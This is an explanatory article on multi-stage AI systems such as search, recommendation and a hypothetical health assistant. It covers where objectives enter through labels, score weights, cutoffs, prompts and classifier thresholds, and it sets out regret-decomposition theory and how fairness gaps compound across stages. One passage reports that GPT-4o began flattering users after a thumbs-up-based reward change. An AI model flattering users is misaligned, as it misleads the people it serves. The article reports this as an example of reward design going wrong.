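# Objectives in multi-stage AI systems: where they enter and how to audit each stage

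## How multi-stage AI systems work and where objectives enter them

In a multi-stage AI system, several models, tools or rules each pass their output to the next. Web search, video recommendation, online advertising and most chatbots that cite sources work this way. Typically, a search step finds material, a ranking step orders it, a language model (a program that has learned to write from huge amounts of text) composes a reply, and a classifier may block the reply before anyone sees it.

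Each part of the system is a stage, which its builders train, configure or instruct to favour something, such as pages that resemble the question or videos that people watch to the end. Whatever a stage favours is its local objective, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a goal. This can differ from the system objective, which is what the whole product should achieve. When they differ, the product can end up serving a goal that nobody chose, and anyone investigating a bad outcome first has to find where in the chain it arose.

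Such products are compound AI systems, which Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* as systems that handle AI tasks through several interacting parts, such as repeated calls to a model, a retriever or an outside tool. A single model, by contrast, is just a statistical function, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent systems" and "language model pipelines". "Multi-stage" emphasizes the order of the parts. Upstream stages, near the start, limit what downstream stages, near the user, have to work with.

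### One request, step by step

Suppose a company publishes health pages and runs a health-information assistant. A user asks the assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets.

First, the retriever picks 100 pages from a collection of a million web pages. To do this quickly, it compares a list of numbers for the question with lists that the company has computed in advance for every page, and picks the pages whose lists are closest. The reranker, which is slower and more accurate, processes the question together with each of the 100 pages and gives every page a score. A hand-written rule then adds a small bonus to the score of any page from the company's own site, and the reranker keeps the five pages with the highest scores. The generator, a general-purpose language model that the company rents from another firm, receives these pages, the question and a prompt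 (the company's written instructions), and writes an answer. Finally, a safety classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. If the estimate is above 0.9, the user gets a standard refusal instead of the answer.

Researchers call the ranking part of such a system a cascade, because each stage scores what the previous one kept and passes on only the top of it. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems*, write this as a repeated operation. In slightly simplified notation:

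$$R_0 = \mathrm{top}_{K_0}(D;\, M_0), \qquad R_i = \mathrm{top}_{K_i}(R_{i-1};\, M_i)$$

Here $D$ is the whole collection, $M_i$ is the scoring model at stage $i$, $K_i$ is the cutoff (the number of items the stage passes on) and $R_i$ is the resulting list. In the assistant, $D$ holds a million pages, $K_0 = 100$ and $K_1 = 5$. Every list is a subset of the one before it, so a page the retriever ranks 101st cannot reach the user, however highly the reranker would have scored it. If that page would have led to a better answer, the system loses some reward compared with the best possible choice, a loss theorists call regret.

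Oosterhuis and colleagues tested other arrangements, in which a learned policy chooses which documents a compute-intensive model examines and the rest keep a default score from the first ranking. But they describe the cascade as close to a consensus in their field over the past decade.

### Why builders split the work

The main reason for using a cascade is to save computing time. Suppose the retriever takes a tenth of a microsecond per page and the reranker takes two milliseconds. Running the reranker on all million pages would take more than half an hour per question, while the cascade takes about 0.3 seconds. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini, 2023) describes the same logic in web search, where each stage removes weak candidates so that the next one can use a more complex model. It cites an estimate, from an experiment at Microsoft's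 search engine Bing, that every 100 milliseconds saved raised revenue by 0.6%.

Splitting a system into stages also gives builders more control. Zaharia and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge is limited to its training data, whereas a retriever can fetch yesterday's news, or only the files a particular user may open. A filter after the model can catch outputs that training failed to prevent.

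In a large company, one team may own retrieval and another ranking, and outside firms supply many of the models. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents (systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often with tools). Of these agents, 59% combined several models, and about 70% used off-the-shelf models that the builders prompted but never retrained. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used closed-source models. The percentages are rough because the survey dates from 2025 and probably overrepresents the researchers' professional networks.

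As a result, hardly anyone trains the whole chain at once. Engineers can train a single neural network end to end because calculus lets them trace the output error back through every layer. They can't trace it through a search engine or a hand-written rule in the middle of the chain. Bruch and colleagues note that builders often train ranking stages independently, even though each stage's decisions affect the next. *Optimas* (2025) proposes learning a local reward for each component, such that raising it reliably raises the reward of the whole system. Without a step like this, a better score at one stage may not help the product at all.

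### Where objectives enter

An entry point is any place where an objective gets into the system. It may look like a goal, such as a reward, or like routine configuration, such as the number 100 in the retriever's settings.

Training labels are the most familiar place where objectives enter. A reranker learns from examples that people have labeled by how relevant a page is to a question. Bruch and colleagues report that large search engines employ thousands of quality raters to do this labeling and give them detailed guidelines. If the assistant's rating guidelines cover whether a page is about ibuprofen and blood pressure but not whether it is medically correct, the reranker will learn to put on-topic pages near the top even when they are wrong.

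Choosing a measure of success also means choosing what to reward. NDCG, a popular measure of ranking quality, gives a page with relevance grade $y$ a gain of $2^y - 1$ and then discounts it by position. Grade 4 earns 15 and grade 3 earns 7, so before any discount, one grade 4 page counts for more than two grade 3 pages. A company that wanted users to see several decent sources side by side would need a different formula. NDCG also changes in jumps as pages swap places, so builders usually substitute a smoother loss (the quantity that training reduces), and the stage optimises that loss rather than NDCG itself.

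Rewards based on user behaviour can also be biased. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work on the recommender of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, warn in *UniRec* that long videos may earn higher watch-time rewards simply because they are long. A ranking stage can then improve its training score by promoting long videos as a group, without getting better at identifying which long videos people like. An assistant that rewarded reading time would have the same problem with long pages.

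Once the assistant is live, the company can also learn from which cited pages users click, but clicks give no information about pages users didn't see. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) models a click as a product, $C = E \cdot R$, where $E$ is 1 if the user saw the item and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is its true relevance. For an unseen page, $C$ is 0 whatever $R$ is. Only five pages per question can receive a click in the assistant, so the later stages determine what data the earlier ones learn from. The owner's rule puts company pages in front of users, users click on some of them, and the next version of the reranker learns from those clicks to favor company pages. If the company deletes the rule a year later, the trained model can still have that preference.

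A known weakness of industrial rankers is that they can inherit biases from the earlier system that chose what to display. *MELODI* (2026), a ranking model that learned from purchases among displayed products, comes with a warning that it does not correct for these biases and can perpetuate them. The usual correction weights each observation by one divided by its chance of being shown. This works for rarely shown items but not for pages that had no chance of being shown, because the weight would require dividing by zero. To correct for those, the company would have to show some pages at random.

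Weights that combine scores are easier to spot. Most ranking stages predict several things about an item and add the weighted predictions, as the feed of the social network X does with predicted reactions to a post. Kong and colleagues give an example formula with weights of 1.5 for a predicted click, 2.0 for a like and 3.0 for a long view. They stress that this combining step, not the prediction model, determines which items pass a stage.

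The assistant can have a formula of the same kind. Say the reranker predicts each page's relevance and the chance of a click, and computes

score = relevance + 0.5 × click chance + 0.08 if the page is the company's own.

Two pages are candidates for the fifth and last place. A hospital page has relevance 0.80 and click chance 0.20, for a score of 0.90. A company page has relevance 0.70 and click chance 0.30, for a score of 0.85. The bonus raises the company page's score to 0.93, so it takes the place.

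Two stages with identical weights can still behave differently. Kong and colleagues fixed the formula at the ranking stage and tried thousands of weight combinations at the stage before it, to find the one that ordered items most consistently with the ranking stage across 10,000 requests. The best combination differed from the ranking stage's weights. The two stages handle different candidates and make predictions of different quality, so the same formula produces different orderings. Finding the same formula at two stages therefore doesn't show an auditor that both favour the same things.

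The candidate pool and the cutoff are technical choices that also determine which pages can appear. The pool is whatever the company put in its collection of a million pages, and a guideline that exists only as a scanned PDF may be missing. According to Bruch and colleagues, a larger cutoff may improve the final list but makes the next stage slower. With the timings above, passing on 1,000 pages instead of 100 would add almost two seconds to each answer. An engineer who keeps the cutoff at 100 to avoid that delay also prevents lower-ranked pages from appearing. The cutoff affects training as well, because the reranker learns from the candidates that the retriever supplies.

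The objective is easiest to see in filters and hand-written rules, at least for those who can read the code. The bonus for the owner's pages has a real counterpart in Google Search. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), a decision under the EU's Digital Markets Act, found that Google Search treats services of its parent company Alphabet more favourably in its ranking, including those for comparing shops and finding flights and lodging. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reported a fine of 460 million euros.

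A filter usually also needs a threshold, the score at which it acts. *FlexGuard* (2026), a moderation model that gives text a risk score from 0 to 100, has preset thresholds of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. The suggested default is 40, so a company that doesn't choose its own threshold adopts the developers' judgment of how strict moderation should be.

Prompts set objectives for the generator, as weights do for the ranker. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 79% of deployed agents relied on manually written prompts. Suppose the assistant's prompt specifies a reassuring tone and at most 120 words, and one of the five pages has a warning about kidney damage in its last paragraph. The generator has to leave something out, and both instructions make it more likely to omit the warning. The person who wrote the prompt may only have wanted to avoid long, alarming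 answers.

A general-purpose model also brings preferences that its developer gave it for other reasons or by accident. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, began flattering users in 2025 after a change that included a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a set of language models on moderation, using the same prompt and the same items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful content. A company that picks one of these models as its safety classifier is therefore also choosing how strictly it moderates, perhaps without noticing.

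Retrievers inherit tendencies in the same way. According to *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), encoder models, which process a text as a whole, mildly favour the start of a document even before any training for retrieval. Decoder models, which process it from left to right, favour the end. The company's retriever would therefore give the kidney warning in the last paragraph more or less weight depending on which type of model it was built on.

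The last place objectives enter is outside the running system, in the tests a company runs before releasing a change. Often the company gives the new version to some users and compares their results with those of users on the old version (an A/B test). Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they interviewed had no formal benchmark and relied on A/B tests or expert feedback. Kuaishou tested *UniRec* for nine weeks, saw total watch time rise by 0.675% and active users by 0.189%, and deployed it fully. If the assistant's owner counts clicks on cited pages, a change that makes answers less complete may well pass, because users then have to click to find the rest. Over dozens of releases, choosing changes by this metric shapes the whole product much as a training signal would, even though the metric appears in no stage's code.

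### Reading an objective off a threshold

A threshold says something fairly exact about priorities, and the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is harmful. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive, here a wrong block, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, here a harmful answer that gets through. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper option when

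$$p \;\ge\; \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives it in this form. An auditor can also use the rule to infer the cost ratio from a threshold, because a system that blocks above a threshold $t$ acts as if $C_{FP}/C_{FN} = t/(1-t)$. The assistant's threshold of 0.9 therefore weights a wrong block nine times as heavily as a miss. A threshold of 0.5, the default in most classifiers, weights them equally, and 0.1 weights a miss nine times as heavily as a wrong block.

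A threshold of 0.9 looks odd for health advice, because a wrong block sends the user to look elsewhere, while a miss may lead to a dangerous combination of drugs. The company may have a good reason, or an engineer may have raised the number after complaints about refusals. The formula gives the ratio that the system acts on, but it cannot show that anyone had a ratio in mind. Thresholds can also be chosen automatically. One of the two methods in *FlexGuard* tries different values on a small validation set (labelled examples set aside for tuning) and by default picks the one with the best F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses.

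If the company offers costs in its defence, they are worth checking. Elkan shows how easily people write down contradictory costs by measuring them from different baselines. For example, a published dataset on bank loans set the cost of refusing a loan at 0 for a bad applicant and 1 for a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way.

The calculation also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are harmful. Sellers usually check calibration on the model's direct output. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured it further down the chain, in Microsoft's advertising system. There, a model scores how likely each ad is to be relevant, filters remove some ads, and the score then determines which remaining ads pass a quality threshold. The average gap between predicted and actual relevance rates was under 2 percentage points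 at the model's output and about 8 points after filtering, with the model unchanged.

The cause is selection. If a filter uses only the score itself, the scores stay calibrated. If it uses other information that bears on the outcome, the ads that remain at a given score differ from all the ads the model gave that score. Among the highest-scoring ads in Microsoft's system, true relevance was 6 to 24 points lower than the score. With an error of that size in the assistant's classifier, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability between 0.66 and 0.84, and the implied cost ratio would be roughly 2 to 5 instead of 9. Somani and colleagues expect the same failure in moderation pipelines, though they measured it only in advertising and in simulations on public recommendation and advertising data.

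They fixed this by refitting the scores on the ads that survive filtering. In a live test in two regions, this cut the calibration error before the ad auction by 60% and 71%. It also reduced the share of searches with ads by 3.1% and 9.2%, mainly because bad ads no longer passed the quality thresholds. The threshold rules themselves had not changed, so the objective depends on both the number in the configuration file and what the score means at the point where the system uses it.

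An auditor can learn almost nothing from a classifier's threshold when nearly all its scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a safety classifier that reasons in text before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are zero or one. Moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore change very few decisions.

The same arithmetic applies to a choice between models. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27% of benign items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, against 10% and 54% for OLMo-2-7B. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, OLMo is the better choice only if a wrong block is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a miss. If only a tenth of the traffic is harmful, that threshold falls to about 0.3. The better moderator therefore depends on how the company weighs the two errors and how much harmful content its users send,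 and a ranking by accuracy alone would hide both factors.

### Three questions for an auditor

Suppose the health assistant's answer is based on the company's page and omits the better hospital page. An auditor would need different evidence to find out which stage caused this, which objective that stage was following, and who chose the objective.

An attribution is a judgement that a given stage is responsible. The natural place to start is the trace, the record of what each stage received and produced during one run. In this trace, both pages are among the retriever's 100 but only the company's page is among the reranker's 5, so the reranking stage dropped the hospital page.

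To find the objective, the auditor can try a repair test, which means correcting or replacing one stage's output and rerunning the rest. If the auditor removes the bonus, the hospital page wins the last available place by 0.90 to 0.85. If the auditor keeps the bonus and removes the click term instead, the hospital page also wins, by 0.80 to 0.78. The original outcome therefore needed both the preference for the owner's pages and the preference for clicks, and a report that listed only the bonus as the cause would be incomplete.

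Neither test shows who chose the objective. A manager may have asked for the bonus. The 0.5 on clicks may have come from a series of A/B tests, in which case whoever decided that the tests should count clicks made the choice. The person is harder to identify if the company has deleted the bonus but the reranker has meanwhile learned the same preference from old clicks. The reranker then still has the objective of favouring the owner's pages, but the person who chose that objective wrote it into a rule that no longer exists.

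People outside a company may be unable to answer even the first question. Deda (2026), in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, examined 50,807 German health searches for SE Ranking, a firm that sells search-tracking tools. YouTube was the most cited source in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, with 4.43% of all citations. It ranked 11th in the ordinary results for the same searches. According to NDTV, Google replied that the YouTube content its summaries cite comes from experts at hospitals and clinics. Deda found that 24 of the 25 most cited videos came from medical channels, but those 25 made up less than 1% of the YouTube links.

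Several mechanisms could produce the gap between 1st and 11th place. The summaries may draw on a different pool of candidates from ordinary search, since only 74% of the pages they cite appear in its top 100 results. A reranker may score video transcripts highly because they resemble spoken questions. The transcripts may also be easier for the generator to quote, or a rule may favour a site that Google owns. Citation counts are equally consistent with all of these explanations, and only Google's own traces could distinguish them.

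## What ranking theory proves about separately trained stages

Google's traces would show at which stage each page dropped out of the summaries, but not how much worse each stage made the results for the user, or whether a stage's errors came from its own training or from another stage. Theorists have studied these questions most closely in a simple system where one or more retrievers pass candidates to a single ranker and the final choice earns a numerical reward.

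### The retriever's recall is a ceiling

In a cascade, later stages cannot recover a page that the retriever drops. The whole system's recall therefore cannot exceed the retriever's recall, which is the share of relevant items that the retriever passes on. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, proves this in one line.

Wang (2026) acknowledges in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* that practitioners already know this, but quantifies it. In a test with one correct item per user, the average NDCG of any reranker is at most the share of users whose correct item is among the candidates. On a dataset of Amazon films, with 53,709 items and 100 candidates per user, that share was 2.95%, so even a perfect reranker would score no more than 0.0295. Across eight datasets, the share ranged from 2% to 19%. Some published tests hide this limit by placing the correct item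 among the candidates by hand. On Wang's three main datasets, scores fell by 92–95% when the candidates came from a real retriever instead.

The ceiling depends on which candidates the reranker processes. If a language model has room for only 30 of the 100 candidates, the other 70 do not raise the ceiling. Wang therefore divides each reranker's score by the ceiling for its own window, which separates poor reranking from missing candidates. On the Amazon beauty dataset, the retriever lost most of the correct items, and every reranker achieved less than 16% of what its candidates allowed. Wang does not claim that the same holds for production systems, which have richer data and may have much higher recall.

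In document search, the cutoff alone can greatly change how many of the correct documents are included. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a retriever that placed 87% of the correct documents for a mathematics task in its top 1,000 but only 41% in its top 100. Reranking can also make a list worse. When a language model reordered the top 100 by one method, the NDCG score rose from 0.187 to 0.281 on a task about the US Congress but fell from 0.211 to 0.080 on a writing task.

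Part of the ceiling is geometric. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long a retriever's lists of numbers must be if every possible set of $k$ pages out of $n$ is to be the top result for some question. They require the scores of the pages inside and outside the set to differ by at least $2\gamma$, and prove that the length $d$ must satisfy

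$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

Two questions that return different sets must have vectors that point in clearly different directions, and a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only a limited number of them. For a million pages, 100 candidates and $\gamma = 0.1$, each page needs at least 425 numbers. For 1,000 candidates, the bound rises to 3,296 numbers per page, while most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000. Real requirements are higher than the bound. With 100 documents and sets of two, the bound is 4, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they fitted the numbers directly to the test answers. Users don't ask for every possible combination of pages, so the theorem doesn't show that the retriever is unable to return any particular set a user needs. But the number of dimensions is another place where an objective enters the system, because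 an engineer who reduces it to save memory also reduces the number of sets the retriever can return.

### An exact division of the loss

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, use a simple accounting rule for the two stages. In their model each retriever, which they call a nominator, has its own pool of items and passes on one of them per request. The ranker picks one of these candidates and shows it to the user. Let $a^*$ be the best item in the whole collection, $\tilde a$ the best item among the candidates, $a$ the item that the ranker picks, and $r$ the expected reward. The regret for one request is $r(a^*) - r(a)$. Subtracting and adding $r(\tilde a)$ gives

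$$r(a^*) - r(a) = \underbrace{r(a^*) - r(\tilde a)}_{\text{retriever regret}} + \underbrace{r(\tilde a) - r(a)}_{\text{ranker regret}}.$$

Suppose the best item is worth 1, the best candidate 1/2 and the chosen item 1/4. The total regret is 3/4, of which 1/2 is retriever regret and 1/4 is ranker regret. Neither part can be negative, because the best item $a^*$ is at least as good as the best candidate $\tilde a$, which is at least as good as the chosen item. The two parts sum to the total regret whatever models the stages use. The same step works for longer chains if one adds and subtracts the value of the best item that survives each stage.

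The division is exact for losses that have already happened, but it does not show how much fixing one stage would reduce the loss. If the company in this example installed a perfect retriever, the ranker might still pick the item worth 1/4. The loss would still be 3/4, all of it ranker regret.

Proposition 1 in the same paper bounds ranker regret for some learning methods. These methods are guaranteed to keep their total regret after $T$ requests below a bound $B_T$, even if an adversary who has watched every earlier step chooses the options. Retrievers are just one way of choosing the options, so a ranker that uses such a method also keeps its ranker regret below $B_T$. Its builders can train it as if the retrievers did not exist. If the bound is good, most of the regret that remains in the long run is retriever regret.

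The guarantee covers rankers that keep learning from their own choices. Many companies instead train the ranker on old logs and then stop updating it. Gupta, Liao and de Rijke (2025), in *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, warn that such a ranker may do worse when a new retriever supplies different candidates, and they propose training the two stages together. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) cites evidence that rerankers also become less effective as the candidate pool grows. Ranker regret can therefore rise after a release that leaves the ranker unchanged.

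### Why the division does not identify the cause

Because later stages determine what data the earlier ones learn from, a ranker can cause a retriever to incur regret. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

Both stages use LinUCB, a rule that estimates each item's reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the system tries items it has little data on. LinUCB is close to optimal when used alone. There are three items, with rewards of 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Retriever A can send only item 1 to the ranker, while retriever B can send item 2 or item 3. The ranker has run long enough to estimate all three rewards accurately, but the retrievers are new.

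1. Retriever B has no data on item 2, so the item gets a large bonus and B passes it on.
2. The ranker compares item 1, worth 1/2, with item 2, worth 1/4, and correctly shows item 1.
3. No user sees item 2, so B's uncertainty about it stays as high as before, and B passes it on again.

Each time this happens, the system earns 1/2 when it could have earned 3/4. Theorists call this regret linear because it grows in proportion to the number of requests, so the average loss never shrinks to zero. By the identity above, the whole loss of 1/4 is retriever regret, since the ranker made the best choice available every time. But B followed a near-optimal rule and lacked only data on item 2, which the ranker never showed because it had a better option. A less experienced ranker would have shown item 2 a few times, and B would have learned to send item 3 to the ranker instead.

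In simulations, training the ranker more beforehand did increase the regret of the whole system. Hron and colleagues fixed this by adding three lines of code that make the retriever adopt the ranker's estimate and level of certainty whenever the retriever is less certain about the item it has just passed on. With this change, a better-trained ranker reduced regret. An auditor who saw only how the loss was divided would have recommended work on the retriever's model, although the retriever lacked information from the ranker.

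The deadlock depends on a mismatch between the retrievers and the ranker. If all the retrievers have the same features and starting data as the ranker, the two-stage system behaves exactly like a single LinUCB system. In industry, however, the ranker has often been running longer than its retrievers, and retrievers nearly always use features that take less compute.

### Two standard ways to train a retriever

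A company with several retrievers can train each one on all items it has feedback on, or only on items from that retriever's own pool. Training on everything is the easy default. Training on the retriever's own pool avoids using a small model's limited capacity on items it will never have to score. In Proposition 2 of their 2021 paper, Hron and colleagues prove that each method can lead to linear regret in a case where the other does not.

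The paper's simplest case again has three items, now worth 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Retriever A can pass only item 1 to the next stage, and B chooses between items 2 and 3. Each item has three features, but B can use only two of them, a typical limitation of fast models. The values of those two features are $(0, -1)$ for item 1, $(1, 0)$ for item 2 and $(0, 1)$ for item 3. B predicts an item's reward by multiplying these values by two learned weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and adding the results. Its predictions are therefore $-\beta_2$ for item 1, $\beta_1$ for item 2 and $\beta_2$ for item 3.

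Trained on all items, B looks for the weights that minimise the squared error

$$\left(\tfrac14 + \beta_2\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12 - \beta_1\right)^2 + \left(1 - \beta_2\right)^2.$$

The minimum is at $\beta_1 = 1/2$ and $\beta_2 = 3/8$. If B is trained only on items 2 and 3, it can fit both exactly with $\beta_1 = 1/2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$.

| Item | True reward | B's prediction, trained on all items | B's prediction, trained on its own pool |
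|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A's pool) | 1/4 | −3/8 | not needed |
| 2 (B's pool) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 (B's pool) | 1 | 3/8 | 1 |

After training on all items, B passes item 2 to the ranker, which can then earn at most 1/2, so the system loses 1/2 on every request. After training on its own pool, B passes item 3 and the system loses nothing. Training on all items fails because items 1 and 3 are exact opposites in the two features B can use, so each positive reward observed for item 1 lowers the prediction for item 3. B lacks the feature that would tell them apart. Showing one of the three items at random would earn 7/12 on average, more than the system earns when B is trained on all items.

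More data would not help, because these are already the weights B learns from unlimited data. They also fully meet B's local objective, which is to minimize error on the data it was given. The system has a different objective, which is to pass on the best item.

Adding a fourth item can reverse the result. Let the rewards of items 1 to 4 be 3/4, 1, 1/6 and 7/8, with items 2, 3 and 4 in B's pool. B uses two features, which are $(0, -1)$ for items 1 and 2, $(1, 0)$ for item 3 and $(0, 1)$ for item 4. When trained on its own pool, B predicts 1/16 for item 2, 1/6 for item 3 and −1/16 for item 4, so it forwards item 3, the worst of the four. When trained on all four items, B predicts 7/24 for item 2 and forwards it, which is the best choice. Item 1 was misleading in the earlier example, but it is useful evidence here because it has the same features as item 2 and also has a high reward.

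Hron and colleagues describe the pools in their proof as essentially adversarial, so the proposition shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The outcome can also depend heavily on how items are divided into pools. In a version of the proof where the system learns only from the items it shows, both methods fail, each on a different item. Adding a third retriever whose pool contains just one of those items fixes one method, but the other still fails. An auditor therefore cannot judge a retriever's training method without knowing which items the other retrievers cover.

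Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, studies a similar problem, in which a company chooses between finished retrievers by scoring each one on its own, for example by recall. One retriever may score well by passing on popular items, while another passes on rarer items that the ranker could use to get a higher reward. With a perfect ranker, the right measure of a retriever is the reward of the best item it passes on. Chapagain proves that for any score that ignores what the ranker can do with the candidates, there is a case in which the company picks the wrong retriever and loses all of the possible reward. The proof does not require linear models. Like Proposition 2, it does not show how often the problem occurs.

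### How the loss moves between stages

Hron and colleagues also ran experiments with learning systems. In the synthetic experiments, the reward was a linear function of an item's features plus a little noise. The ranker used all the features, and each retriever used a random subset. For more realistic data, they used Amazon products, and a system earned 1 for choosing a correct product category and 0 otherwise. They varied the number of items, features and retrievers, and repeated each setting 30 times.

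On both datasets, the two-stage systems did much better than a single-stage system that used the retrievers' limited features, because the ranker could correct some of the retrievers' mistakes. On the Amazon data, performance improved as the number of retrievers grew, and the majority of the loss shifted from retriever regret to ranker regret.

This could happen even if the retrievers learned nothing. About a tenth of the Amazon options earned the full reward. If each retriever picks at random from its own pool, the chance that at least one of $N$ retrievers passes on a correct option is about $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 19% for two retrievers, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. With enough candidates, retriever regret is usually zero, and any remaining regret is ranker regret by definition. Low retriever regret is therefore weak evidence that the retrievers are good.

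The shift also depends on there being many good options. If only one page in the health assistant's collection of a million answered the question, twenty random picks would find it 0.002% of the time. An auditor who compares how two systems divide their losses needs to know the number of candidates and roughly how many good items exist.

### Training the retriever with the ranker in mind

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Learning in Two-stage Recommender Systems*, proposed a retriever objective that takes the ranker into account. As Gupta and colleagues set it out, the chance that the system shows item $a$ for request $s$ is

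$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{A} p(A \mid s)\, q(a \mid A, s),$$

where $p$ is the retriever's probability of passing on the candidate set $A$, and $q$ is the ranker's probability of then choosing $a$. Training uses a log of items shown by an older system $\pi_0$ and the rewards that they earned. It multiplies each reward by an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

and adjusts the retriever to increase the average of these weighted rewards. If the old system showed a page for 10% of such requests and the new one would show it for 30%, its reward counts three times. The ranker stays fixed, and the retriever gets no credit for passing on an item that the ranker would never choose. According to Hron and colleagues, the method brought significant improvements, including over a version whose weights ignored the ranker.

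The older method becomes unstable with many candidates. Kiyohara, Curmei and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking*, trace this to how it assigns credit. If the candidates are A, B and C and the user likes A, the update makes the whole set more likely, including C, which the user never saw. The number of samples needed to average out this misplaced credit grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Their alternative raises only the probability that the candidate set includes A. In a simulation with 20 candidates, it reached 95% of the older method's final reward about three times faster. The older method often did slightly better in the end, because the alternative introduces some bias.

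The shortcut is safe only if the ranker is reasonably good. Under the theorem's condition, if a good item is worth twice as much as a bad one, the ranker must be less than twice as likely to choose the bad one, given that each is a candidate. Training failed with a ranker that preferred the worst items.

A retriever trained in this way can also learn the ranker's objective. Suppose the health assistant's bonus for company pages makes the reranker very unlikely to choose a certain hospital page. Training then gives the retriever little reward for passing that page on, so it may learn to stop. The trace would show that the retriever dropped the page, although the cause was the bonus in the reranking stage.

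### What the proofs assume

Hron and colleagues prove Proposition 2 for linear models and leave other models for later work. They also assume that the system shows a single item, whereas search engines and feeds show lists. Kiyohara and colleagues allow for lists, but only if the reward for each item does not depend on the other items, which excludes any benefit from variety. None of the experiments ran on a production system, and Hron and colleagues caution that their findings on recommenders may not apply to information retrieval without adaptation.

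The hardest assumption to meet in an audit is that the rewards are known. Computing retriever regret requires the reward of the best item in the collection, which the logs don't contain if no user ever saw that item. In *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) calculate the resulting error when a company uses old logs to evaluate a new retriever. The standard importance-weighted estimate assigns zero reward to every newly available item. If the ranker would choose such items for 30% of requests and they earn 0.5 on average, the estimate is too low by 0.15. The researchers reduce the error by using similar old items in place of new ones and by predicting the missing rewards, but both corrections depend on how well the old data represents the new items.

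Even with complete data, regret measures only the loss of whatever reward the company has chosen. If that reward is clicks, a health assistant with zero regret at either stage may still leave out the warning about kidney damage.

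## Why fair stages can form an unfair pipeline

Regret is an average over requests, so it does not show who bears the loss. A system with low regret can still repeatedly pass over the same group of people or the same kind of source, even if each stage is fair on its own. Most of the proofs use hiring as an example, where a first stage selects some applicants and a second stage scores them, much as a retriever passes candidates to a ranker.

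### Two definitions of fairness

Equal opportunity is about groups. It requires that qualified people pass at the same rate whichever group they belong to. If $\hat Y = 1$ means that a person passes, $Y = 1$ that the person is qualified, and $A$ is the person's group, then

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = 1).$$

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar chances of being selected. It needs a task-specific distance $D(u,v)$ between any two people, ranging from 0 for two equally qualified people to 1. If $p_u$ is the chance that the system selects person $u$, the selection is individually fair when $|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$ for every pair. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have chances of 50% and 60%, but not 50% and 70%.

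Individual fairness requires someone to choose a measure of distance between people, and it is hard to agree on one. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) note in *Fairness Under Composition* that group fairness definitions are attractive in practice because auditors can measure them without a distance.

### How gaps multiply

Suppose each of two stages passes 50% of the qualified people who reach it from group A, but only 40% of those from group B. At each stage, B's pass rate is 80% of A's. Over both stages, 25% of A's qualified people and 16% of B's get through, so B's overall rate is 64% of A's. A third stage with the same gap would lower it to 51%.

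*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) proves the general rule that the ratios of the stages multiply. In its example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs, and the company interviews 20 of them. If the company gives qualified minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview and then hires at equal rates, it hires 0.5 minority applicants on average. The average is the same if it interviews at equal rates and applies the factor of three when hiring.

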